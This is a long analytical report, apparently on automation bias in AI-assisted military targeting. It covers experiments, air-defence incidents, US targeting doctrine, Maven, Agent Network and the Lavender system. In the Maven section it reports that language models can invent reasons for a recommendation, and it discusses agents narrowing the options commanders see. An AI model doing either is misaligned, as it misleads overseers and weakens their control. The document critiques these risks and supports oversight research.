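The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. The 8.3% and 18.2% are estimates of how often people switched when the advice was wrong, adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. They are about twice as high because the advice was wrong about half the time. The gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians) do not overlap.

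It is harder to say why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. They got 77% of their practice answers right, against 52% for the civilians, which is little better than chance, and they knew more about AI. But the adjusted estimates account for both differences, and neither practice scores nor AI background significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. Military training is a plausible explanation, but so are the academy's selection of its students and the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that training made the difference.

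The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that aversion was far more common than bias. The 45% figure may overstate aversion, because it counts everyone who did not switch after correct advice, which seems to include people whose first answer was already correct. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there should have been about 519 trials in total, and the analysis includes 516. The researchers therefore do not appear to have removed the trials in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would wrongly count as averse to algorithms.

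The true rate of aversion could be far lower than 45%, but it cannot be determined from the published totals. Kahn and colleagues call the measure narrow and say it cannot separate distrust of the AI from a person's confidence in their own answer.

### How many errors get through

The conditional rates make it possible to estimate how many of a model's errors survive a human check:

> errors passed on = outputs × model's error rate × share of wrong outputs that the reader accepts

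Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. Readers who accept wrong advice at the cadets' rate of 8.3% would pass on about 4 of these errors, and those who accept it at the civilians' rate of 18.2% would pass on about 9. Using the 3.9% and 9.0% figures here would count the proportion of wrong advice twice and understate the errors that get past the human check by about half.

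The next table adds the rate at which students in the 1999 study followed wrong instructions, and a better model that errs in 2% of cases.

| Share of wrong outputs accepted | Errors passed on if the model errs in 5% of cases | If it errs in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% (cadets) | 4 | 2 |
| 18.2% (civilians) | 9 | 4 |
| 65% (students with an aid) | 33 | 13 |

A more accurate model can therefore lead to more errors in finished work if it makes its readers careless. An agency that cut the error rate from 5% to 2% would lose the whole benefit if its analysts began accepting about 21% of wrong outputs instead of 8.3%. Whether vigilance falls that far in practice is unknown, but the review of accurate and variable aids suggests that it does fall.

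Rejecting good advice also causes errors. The model that errs in 5% of cases gives 950 correct outputs in every 1,000. If readers replaced just 1% of those with a wrong answer, they would add 9 or 10 errors, more than twice as many as would get through at the cadets' rate. Managers who respond to a scandal by telling staff to distrust everything the tool produces may make assessments worse.

The arithmetic also counts a misspelled street name and a missing shelter as one error each, even though the missing shelter matters more in targeting.

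### From aircraft to text

Most of the differences between an analyst reading a machine summary and a cadet looking at a wing make the analyst more likely to rely too much on the machine.

The cadets answered before they saw any advice, so following the AI meant changing their answer. An analyst who opens a model's draft has no earlier answer and can accept a sentence by doing nothing. The students in the 1999 study also recorded no answer first, and they followed wrong instructions far more often than the cadets and civilians did. The comparison is only suggestive, because the students were also busy with a joystick and had a much more reliable aid.

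The AI in the aircraft studies was also wrong about half the time. Participants who paid attention could notice this, at least in the rounds where they could see the answer. People using a model that is right 95 times in 100 get far fewer reminders to be careful.

Verification was also quick. In the easier rounds the evidence was a single picture, whereas an analyst may have to search a long report to check one sentence of a summary. A model's text also contains many claims, so an analyst can check some of them properly and still accept a false one.

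The most serious gap in the evidence concerns omissions, which seem to be the more common fault when models condense long records. The West Point experiment could not test them, because participants who received no advice had no second chance to answer. The closest evidence is still that the students missed 41% of unannounced events. If a summary left out an important fact in 50 of 1,000 cases and analysts overlooked it at that rate, about 20 of the omissions would go unnoticed. The actual number may be higher, because the students had the gauges in front of them the whole time, while the report about the families was not among the documents the search returned.

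Other differences favour professional analysts, who know their subject, often have hours rather than seconds, and have careers at stake. Nitzl and colleagues found that soldiers were no more confident with AI than without it, and the British officials in the exercise by Hughes and colleagues were wary of the AI's findings.

But professionals' accounts of their own caution are weak evidence of how they act. Aviation Today describes a simulator test in which pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

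People's memories of what they checked are also unreliable. In a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, some pilots explained their decisions by "remembering" confirming signals that had never appeared. An analyst asked after a failed strike whether they checked the sources could sincerely give a false answer. A log of which reports they opened, and for how long, would be more reliable.

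### The Patriot shootings and the USS Vincennes

Two air defence disasters show these errors in combat. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track aircraft by radar, help to identify them, and can fire missiles with or without a person's confirmation. But the two services taught their crews to use them in nearly opposite ways.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, though nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) counts these as three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory counts two, or 18% of engagements.

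The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default, and its training relied on rote drills. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that operators learned to trust the software, according to SpaceNews. Human approval was a formal part of the process but added little protection. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point out that in some of the incidents the system was not in its fully automatic mode, and a person approved a wrong identification and confirmed the engagement. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide.

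The crews were only partly at fault, because they had inherited a flawed tool and the habit of trusting it. The equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones had already performed badly in training exercises, and nobody had fixed it. Ding traces this to how the Pentagon bought the software, which left most operator testing until it was too late to change the basic design.

The Navy's training, by contrast, stressed that sailors were responsible for decisions and that parts of the equipment could fail. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter. The ship fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had reported that the plane was descending toward them, although the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

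The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff repeated the error in the Pentagon's first public account, saying that the plane was diving and was between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. The Navy's investigation found that it was at 10,000 feet and climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes incident as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew, under extreme stress, rejected a correct reading in favour of a wrong judgement. Ding presents evidence for a different explanation. The Aegis display gave an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper during a battle. An engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for adding an indicator of altitude change.

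The system may also have reassigned the airliner's tracking number. In this account, when the crew asked about the original number, the computer returned data on a US Navy plane landing on an aircraft carrier. The crew would then have trusted accurate data about the wrong aircraft, which is close to the opposite of aversion.

The evidence does not settle which account is right, so the Vincennes incident is weak evidence that people distrust machines. It better supports the claim that correct information is useless when the user cannot find it in time. A language model's summary can have the same defect if it puts a crucial qualifier, such as "may", in an endnote that takes four clicks to open, because the officer may never see it.

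### What reduces the bias and what does not

The obvious remedies did poorly in Skitka's second experiment, which used the same simulator with 144 students. Some worked alone and some in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. In training, one group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, another that they had to, and a third learned about errors of commission and omission and how to avoid them.

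Working in pairs made no significant difference, and neither did the "Verify" prompt or the order to check everything. Students who were taught about the errors followed fewer of the six wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 (43%) compared with 3.84 for those with the ordinary training. But they missed as many unannounced events as the other students.

These results are evidence against two simple safeguards, a banner that tells analysts to verify AI output and a rule that two people must sign. But the pairs shared one screen, and the second student had to solve multiplication problems at the same time. Two reviewers who read the sources separately might do better, though a second officer who glances at the first one's screen between other duties probably would not.

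Formal responsibility may not change behaviour much either. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more often and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful. Policies that make a named person responsible for each judgement establish who takes the blame, but they may not make that person open the sources.

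The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that awareness does not address causes such as poor design and working conditions. They add that automation bias is hard to prove when nobody knows what the right decision would have been. Intelligence agencies constantly have this problem because they may never learn whether an assessment was correct.

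Telling users how well a tool has performed can shift their trust. The cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. The description hardly affected the comparable civilians, and it raised switching by less than two percentage points among all 9,000 participants in the earlier survey. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust.

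In the experiment, however, the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so an adviser described as "extensively tested" was no more accurate than one described as still in testing. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but a false or outdated accuracy claim would have misled them more than it would have misled the civilians.

Having analysts decide before they see the advice is promising, for the reasons given in the comparison between the cadets and the students, but none of these experiments tested it against showing the advice first. It could also lead analysts to trust the advice too little. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were less willing to switch their answers if they had done better in the practice rounds, and analysts who have written down a judgement may stick to it even when the model is right.

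The evidence for interface design is somewhat stronger. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs push users to think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. These findings are another reason to show the source passage beside each claim in a machine summary.

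More prominent alerts are a weaker fix. After a series of crashes, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more warnings and checks on driver attention. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that drivers could easily ignore the instructions that came with it. Four months after the recall, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into the update. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend that organizations set qualification standards for users, retest them when a system changes, and regularly review whether their procedures still suit the technology. The Patriot case supports regular reviews, because crews had learned to trust the machine from the Army's own rules and drills.

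### Loss of skill

Over-reliance can also weaken people's ability to check the machine. Automation has made flying much safer, but it has also given pilots fewer occasions to handle difficult situations themselves. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn that pilots may therefore be less able to take over when the automation fails. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article in Military Times, similarly argues that soldiers whose only task is to approve a machine's proposals lose concentration because they have little to do, and in time lose the skill to supervise the machine.

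Much of an analyst's expertise comes from years of reading raw reports, including dull ones, and relying on machine summaries could erode it. Analysts learn from raw reports, for example, that "the old kiln" is the local name for the Marev tile works, or that a certain informant exaggerates. Senior analysts can use this knowledge when they review a machine summary. New analysts who work from summaries from their first day may never acquire it, and they will later become the reviewers. The damage would therefore appear slowly, and managers might not notice it while experienced staff were still catching the errors.

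This fear is reasonable but unproven. The evidence from aviation mostly concerns flying an aircraft, which differs from judging a source, and the experiments in this section each tested people over a short period. A tool could improve analysts' knowledge if it led them to more original reports. FactSet's platform seems to have done this for financial analysts, though their forecasts got worse.

Pilots keep their skills by sometimes flying without the automation, and Aviation Today suggests that those who do so are probably also better at monitoring it. Agencies could similarly have analysts regularly prepare some assessments from the raw reports, without a model. Comparing these assessments over several years would show whether unaided analysis was getting worse. The exercise would take some of the time that the models are supposed to save, so it would be easy to cancel in a busy month.

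## How a target moves from detection to approval

Before a US strike, analysts, planners, lawyers and a commander check each possible target. Any of them may catch a machine's error, but most work from a file that someone else prepared. An error that enters early can therefore pass several later checks that serve a different purpose.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the most detailed public description of the process. US commanders follow this targeting doctrine in all but exceptional circumstances. The Joint Chiefs' *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) contains the rules on protected sites and on estimating civilian harm. A Joint Chiefs course syllabus (2026) cites a 2024 version of those rules, so some details may have changed.

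### Targets prepared over weeks and targets struck within minutes

Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff already know about, such as an airfield or a fuel depot. They build a file on each one, check it, and either schedule an attack or keep the target ready for one. Regional commands maintain these files in peacetime for their war plans. Planning for each day's air missions has followed a 72-hour timeline for decades, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

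Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours, such as a missile launcher that has just left its shelter. Staff may have only minutes to complete six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess). An aircraft with both sensors and weapons can sometimes complete all six, with a much shorter approval process.

The doctrine sets the same general standards of rigor for both, but it allows for staff knowing less about a target they strike at short notice. A commander can also accept more risk when a target is urgent and important, such as a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction toward friendly forces.

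Deliberate and dynamic targeting are prone to different errors. In the fictional Marev case, an informant reported that soldiers may have assembled drones in a tile works during the winter, and displaced families moved into the site in late April. In dynamic targeting, staff in a hurry might never find the report about the families. A deliberate targeting file prepared in March, however carefully, would be out of date by May because the families arrived after it was written.

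### What each person decides and sees

The steps overlap, and staff often do several at once.

| Step | What a person decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Whether a detection deserves a closer look | Images, intercepts and reports |
| Identifying | What the object is and exactly where it is | Further images and sensor readings |
| Nominating | Whether to propose an attack, and with what priority | The target's file |
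| No-strike check | Whether the site has legal or other protection | The no-strike list and its database |
| Choosing a weapon | What would have the intended effect | The target's size and construction, and weapon test data |
| Estimating civilian harm | How much harm to expect, and who must approve it | Weapon effects, nearby buildings and population data |
| Legal review | Whether the attack would comply with the law and the rules of engagement | The file and the harm estimate |
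| Approval | Whether to approve, change or reject the proposal | A briefing that condenses the file |
| Assessment | Whether the strike worked and whether to repeat it | Images and reports from after the strike |

When staff **find** something, the doctrine lets them class it as "unknown" and keep looking before they decide whether it is a target. They **identify** it by observable characteristics, such as its shape or electronic signals. This works well for a tank but less well for a building, whose use may not be visible from outside. A drone camera could confirm that staff had found the Marev tile works, at the right coordinates, without showing who was inside.

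Staff therefore rely mainly on reports to establish what a building is for. They collect these reports in an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages that also holds planning and legal information. Before they nominate the target, they can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it, which means checking that staff have described its function correctly.

Vetting a target with the intelligence agencies is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity or possible civilian use, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. The agencies' reply doesn't limit the commander's authority to attack. Vetting only some targets makes sense if staff can tell which ones are doubtful. A machine summary that changes "may have assembled drones" to "are assembling drones" removes the doubt that would have led them to request vetting.

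A target must also pass a separate review called validation, in which a board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's objectives and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which set out when forces may attack. The board can reject a lawful target if attacking it would serve no purpose. But if a building with families inside were described as a drone workshop, it would meet these criteria on paper, and the board would have to question the description to discover the families.

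The **no-strike list** records protected places such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies. The regional commander approves it, and several intelligence agencies supply the entries. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, keeps the data on cultural, educational and humanitarian sites. Staff update the list continually, but an improvised shelter appears only if somebody has recognized and reported it. A check that finds no entry is therefore weaker evidence that a building is unprotected than a recent look at the building.

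Staff choose a weapon and estimate civilian harm together, because the expected harm depends on the weapon, its fuze and how it is delivered. Models based on weapon tests predict the damage to the target. To estimate civilian harm, an analyst starts with tables showing how far each weapon's dangerous effects reach, then works through up to five increasingly detailed levels of analysis. The fifth level estimates casualties using population density data. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes to the secretary of defense or the president.

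Analysts qualify for this work in a five-day course with about 18 hours of lectures and 12 hours of practical exercises. They specialize in the effects of weapons, and under the 2015 rules, confirming the target's identity is not primarily their responsibility. An analyst could therefore correctly calculate the danger to houses around the tile works while relying on a file that was wrong about who was inside the works.

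The lawyer advises on the law and the rules of engagement. This is a further check on the reasoning, but the lawyer works from the same file unless they ask for the original reports.

**Approval** begins with another round of condensing, in which staff summarize each target folder in a brief. Planners then present the commander with a prioritized list and a recommended plan, and the commander can approve the list, change it or reject it. In a 30-minute briefing on 200 targets, the commander would have an average of nine seconds for each. This can be reasonable if the staff have done their work well, but the commander's signature is then mainly a check on the staff. If a language model summarizes the reports and also writes the briefs, an error in the first summary can pass through the second before the commander sees it.

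During the operation, staff are supposed to confirm that planned targets are still at the location on file and still worth attacking. The assessment afterwards first covers whether the weapon hit and how much damage it did, and later covers civilian harm. A bomb that destroyed the tile works would count as a hit in the first stage, and the agency would have no software error to record unless someone then investigated who was inside.

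### Inside the Maven Smart System

Maven brings many of these steps onto one screen. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, use it to analyse intelligence and operational data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. Commanders who used to wait hours for a new satellite image now get one within minutes, with possible targets already marked.

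Staff previously had to combine the information themselves, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, told an interviewer that staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. His figures are a recollection, not a measurement, but they explain why officers wanted the system.

Manson reports that Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The data sources relevant to targeting include drone video, radar, intercepts and documents.

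The software places this material on a shared map and draws boxes around possible targets in images and video. A user can confirm or correct the label on each box. Once the user selects a target, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it. The user compares them by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the attack, and watches the result through the same system. CSIS does not mention civilian harm among those factors, so the algorithm may rank the fastest option above one that is safer for people nearby.

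*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) explains that what users see depends on their role and security clearance. This lets allies share the platform without seeing every secret. But an approver might be able to read a claim and not the informant's report it is based on.

Much of what is public about the LLM tools comes from Palantir's own material. In unpublished documents that CSIS reviewed, the company lists six basic capabilities:

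- managing the battlefield picture
- managing targets
- planning and carrying out operations with AI
- detecting objects in images
- deciding what intelligence to share with partners
- generative AI

The documents describe Maven Threads, a tool for analysing uploaded files; Maven Agent Studio, which gives assistants access to an organization's own information and tools; and Maven Logic, which lets staff build LLM-powered functions without writing code. Palantir's fictional 2023 demonstration is still the main public example of an LLM proposing courses of action. Neither Palantir nor Batir, the former Maven official who described the same ability, has published figures on how good the proposals are.

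### Software agents that propose targets

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a further step, Agent Network. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Pentagon is developing the network with its commands for Europe, the Pacific and Latin America, Palantir, and a newer company, Lumbra.

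With the Maven tools described so far, a person usually asks a question or picks a detection. Agents that scan continuously can raise a possibility before anyone asks. This could bring an overlooked threat to a commander's attention, and it avoids the slant of a badly worded question. But the agents also determine which possibilities appear on the screen.

The Pentagon emphasizes that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". A commander still makes the final choice, but from three options rather than the thousands of objects the agents scanned. The commander can question those three but may never learn about a fourth, such as waiting a day for a better image of the tile works. To check the selection, reviewers would need a record of what the agents searched, what they rejected and why. The announcement includes a promise of rigorous testing and oversight, but no test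 results or description of such a record.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports a worry about agents from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text, so some tasks are too complex for it to do reliably. His argument is a reason for caution on hard problems, but it does not set a firm limit on agents, which can write out longer reasoning or pass calculations to ordinary software.

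A Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work directly on Agent Network said that offices across the department were building their own agents and that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge. An agency that doesn't measure an agent's errors can't tell whether the agent should be withdrawn.

### How much faster targeting has become

The best-known staffing claim comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. Probasco reports that the targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Her research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched a development exercise in June 2023.

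The comparison is striking, but Probasco does not say which measure of performance the two cells had in common, or give an error rate for either. The Iraq cell worked in a real war, while the corps fired at practice targets. Some of the 2,000 people may also have done work that other organizations or contractors now do outside the 20-person cell. The exercises are good evidence that software can remove a great deal of manual work, but they don't establish that 20 people can check a target as thoroughly as 2,000 could.

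Army leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to reject a target.

The main figure for LLMs is the estimate, from the unnamed official mentioned earlier, that they make targeting five times faster. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson said that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included LLMs and 5,000 afterwards. This is also a fivefold increase and may have the same origin as the official's estimate, so the two should not count as independent confirmation.

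The 5,000 figure is a claim about how many targets the system could process, not how many were struck. US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in Iran by March 5, in the first week of the war, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Even the busiest reported day was well below 5,000. "Process" could mean anything from listing a possible target to preparing a complete nomination.

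### How much time each target gets

A simple formula shows what these numbers would mean for the people who approve targets:

> t = k × T / N

The average time available to review each target is the total time multiplied by the number of reviewers working at once, divided by the number of targets. One person who reviewed 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each.

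| Targets in 24 hours | One approver | Ten approvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 3 minutes |

Checking a summary against four reports takes 12 minutes at three minutes per source, the assumption used earlier for analysts. With 1,000 targets, ten approvers could check all four reports for each target and have about two minutes left to decide. With 5,000 targets, they would barely have time to open one report for each. Checking all four reports for each of the 5,000 targets would take 42 reviewers on duty at all times, or about 126 people in three eight-hour shifts.

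By the same formula, if all 20 members of the targeting cell worked around the clock and did nothing but review targets, they could spend just under six minutes on each of 5,000 targets a day. At the 1,000 decisions an hour the Army hopes for, they would have 72 seconds for each, although the Army would spread those decisions over many units.

The average can overstate the pressure, mainly because it leaves out work done beforehand. Suppose 900 of 1,000 targets come from files that staff prepared over several weeks, and each needs only a one-minute check that nothing has changed. A single approver would have more than five minutes for each of the 100 new targets. The first day of a planned campaign probably relies heavily on such files. But a one-minute check is enough only if somebody has looked for new information, such as the arrival of the families in Marev.

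The average also overstates the time available for each review in other ways. *N* should include the proposals that reviewers reject. If they reject half, 1,000 strikes require 2,000 reviews, and the single approver has an average of 43 seconds for each. Approvers also need sleep, which reduces the total time available, and targets arrive in bursts, which leaves less time per review during busy periods.

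The formula covers only one step at a time, and the slowest step limits the whole process. Three lawyers on duty around the clock, spending five minutes on each file, could clear 864 files a day. If the software delivered 5,000 a day, the command would have to find more lawyers, leave most of the files waiting, or give each file less than a minute. A faster model therefore creates a queue that puts pressure on the reviewers, but does not by itself shorten the review.

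### Whether speed comes at the cost of checking

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this on the system's design, in which people assign tasks and confirm or correct the software's labels. Cukor's account also supports this conclusion, because if staff really spent 97% of their time gathering data, software that gathered it for them could leave far more time for analysis, even if they also worked faster. CSET similarly expects that AI could let fewer people do air planning faster while maintaining quality and human judgement.

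Manson told GZERO Media about an Army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first but came to accept it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call, but Manson argues that the process behind those calls moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is "quietly eroding".

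Both sides can be right about the same screen, because a button for correcting a label lets users check the label but does not ensure that they do. How much scrutiny each target gets depends on how a command uses the time it saves. It can spend longer on each target if the number of targets stays steady, but a fivefold increase would use up the extra time.

Neither CSIS nor Manson reports the share of wrong proposals that staff catch at different speeds, which would settle the matter. CSIS infers rigor from a feature, and Manson cites one soldier as an example. The cockpit experiments on automation bias give her account some support. The Army could measure the catch rate by planting false targets in an exercise such as Scarlet Dragon and varying the pace.

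Witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control as AI shortens the time they have to intervene, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that confusion about what AI did in Iran has distracted from how quickly armed forces are trading deliberation for speed. Stanley argues that delay is dangerous too, and called the way the Pentagon has always worked "the most risky course of action".

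### Limits proposed for these systems

Some researchers accept that commanders will use such tools and ask what limits would make them safer. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from the story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia. The oracle said he would destroy a great empire, so he attacked and destroyed his own.

They would have commanders ask three questions about any decision-support system:

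- **Scope:** what should people use it for, and what should they not?
- **Data:** does the data support the system's conclusions?
- **Interaction:** do operators understand the output, and how well do they and the machine work together?

Developers should restrict each LLM to a defined set of tasks that testers have checked. Early demonstrations instead presented an all-purpose "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to a drone. People talk to such a system as they would to a companion, so they may keep giving it new kinds of work that nobody has tested it on.

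As Palantir describes them, Maven's LLM tools fit this limit poorly. Threads allows "ad hoc analyses" of whatever a user uploads, and Logic lets staff create new functions. Palantir says functions can be tested in Logic before release, but a command that followed the paper's advice would also need someone to decide which functions were ready for targeting.

Conditions can also move outside the range that developers tested. During the Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers noticed that a detection algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Being able to see the pictures helped them notice the problem. If a language model handled one region's slang badly, the errors would be harder to notice because its summaries would still read well.

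In discussing data, Probasco and colleagues distinguish predictions based on physics from predictions about people. Developers can test a model of a missile's path against many real flights. Predictions of an enemy's next move are harder to test because opponents hide and deceive, and the events of interest are rare. They recommend extra scrutiny for predictions about people. In targeting, that would mean trusting the software more when it calculates blast damage than when it infers what an enemy unit intends.

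Probasco and colleagues prefer that a system report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs, rather than state that there is "a 90% chance of an uprising". An officer can then ask how many cases there were and whether this one is similar. They also warn that LLMs can invent reasons for a recommendation, and cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. An "explain" button in Maven would therefore be a poor substitute for a link to the original report.

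For the people who use the systems, the paper makes five recommendations:

- set conditions for using each system, and stop or change its use when circumstances change
- train operators and require them to qualify, with formal examinations for systems involved in lethal decisions
- keep certifying that each unit can use the system properly
- appoint an AI safety officer in the unit
- record errors and harm, and share at least some of the reports publicly

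These recommendations would address several weaknesses in the process. An operator's qualification could include finding planted errors, and a unit's certification could cap the number of targets per reviewer. The paper proposes neither measure, nor an error rate at which a commander should switch a system off. It warns that organizations may respond to faster tools by cutting staff and expecting commanders to "do more with less". Probasco, its lead author, also documented how much the software can do when reporting on the 20-person targeting cell.

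## Evidence from the wars in Gaza and Iran

Israel's war in Gaza and the US war with Iran are the best-known cases of armed forces using AI to help choose many targets quickly. Neither military has published records of how its staff reviewed the targets the software proposed. Outsiders depend on official statements, a few named witnesses and many unnamed soldiers and officials, so it matters who made each claim.

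### Lavender and Gospel

The Israeli military used two AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza. Neither was an LLM. Gospel proposed buildings and other structures. Lavender scored residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned patterns from data on known militants, such as frequent changes of phone, and searched for the same patterns in data on other residents.

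The Lavender case is relevant to how carefully people check a machine's output when they have many targets to approve. It provides no evidence about lost caveats or invented details in written summaries, because an officer reviewing a target started from a name and a score instead.

The most detailed account of those checks came from the journalist Yuval Abraham, in an April 2024 article for the Israeli magazine +972. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The main check was whether the target was a man, and one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except his approval.

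According to the same officers, the army had checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. It then approved wide use of the system, knowing that about one name in ten was wrong.

If that rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. Confirming that a target was male would have caught few of these errors, because a man who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone would pass. One officer spending 20 seconds on each person could clear the whole list in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Checking four sources for each person, at the 12 minutes per person assumed earlier, would take 7,400 hours. These figures do not measure wrongful deaths, since the army did not necessarily attack everyone Lavender marked.

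The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant, and it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because the military described what its rules required, while Abraham's sources described what they and their colleagues did.

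### Thresholds set by commanders

Later reporting focused more on the commanders who set the rules than on the officer at the screen. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, consider the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. They make this point in a footnote, based on a December 2024 *Washington Post* article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, and do not examine the conflicting testimony. The footnote gives reason to doubt the 20-second figure as a general rule, but it does not refute the officer's account of his own work.

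The threshold for marking people can affect the number of errors more than the review of individual names does. Suppose a strict threshold marks 10,000 people, 2% of them wrongly, and a looser one marks 30,000, 10% of them wrongly. The looser threshold raises the number of errors from 200 to 3,000, and 2,800 of the 20,000 names it adds, or 14%, are wrong. An officer who reviews one name at a time cannot see this change because the names appear in the same format under both thresholds. The person who chose the threshold has already made most of the decision about how many mistakes to accept.

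According to Just Security, a website on law and national security, reporting indicates that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as though they were human decisions. The site presents this as an example of people trusting AI too much, but an officer who approves names quickly because a commander has ordered it is obeying a policy and does not necessarily trust the software too much. Training in automation bias might help officers who do, but it would do little for those whose orders leave no time to check. In that case, the commander would have to change the orders.

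### An Israeli model trained on intercepted conversations

In March 2025, Abraham reported in +972 and the *Guardian* that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was training a language model on a vast collection of intercepted Arabic calls and messages. The report drew partly on a 2024 conference talk in Tel Aviv by Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, a former military intelligence technologist, who said the team tried to gather all the Arabic data the state had ever held. Other details came from unnamed officials, and it was unclear whether the unit had begun using the model.

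Ordinary language models learn mostly from published text and may misread the slang and half-finished sentences of private calls. Training a model on intercepts could reduce these errors, but it also makes the model's claims harder to check. Unlike a model that retrieves an intercept and can link to it, a model trained on millions of conversations may state that a man belongs to an armed group without being able to identify the call behind the statement. An analyst would then need a separate search to find the evidence, if there is any. Because the model learns from conversations that the agency chose to intercept, it may also learn the agency's existing suspicions.

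### Claude and the opening strikes on Iran

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on February 28, 2026. US officials have confirmed only in general terms that AI helped. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video statement in March that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped staff sift large amounts of data within seconds. He added, according to Newswav, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He did not say in the statement what the person making the decision reads beforehand or for how long.

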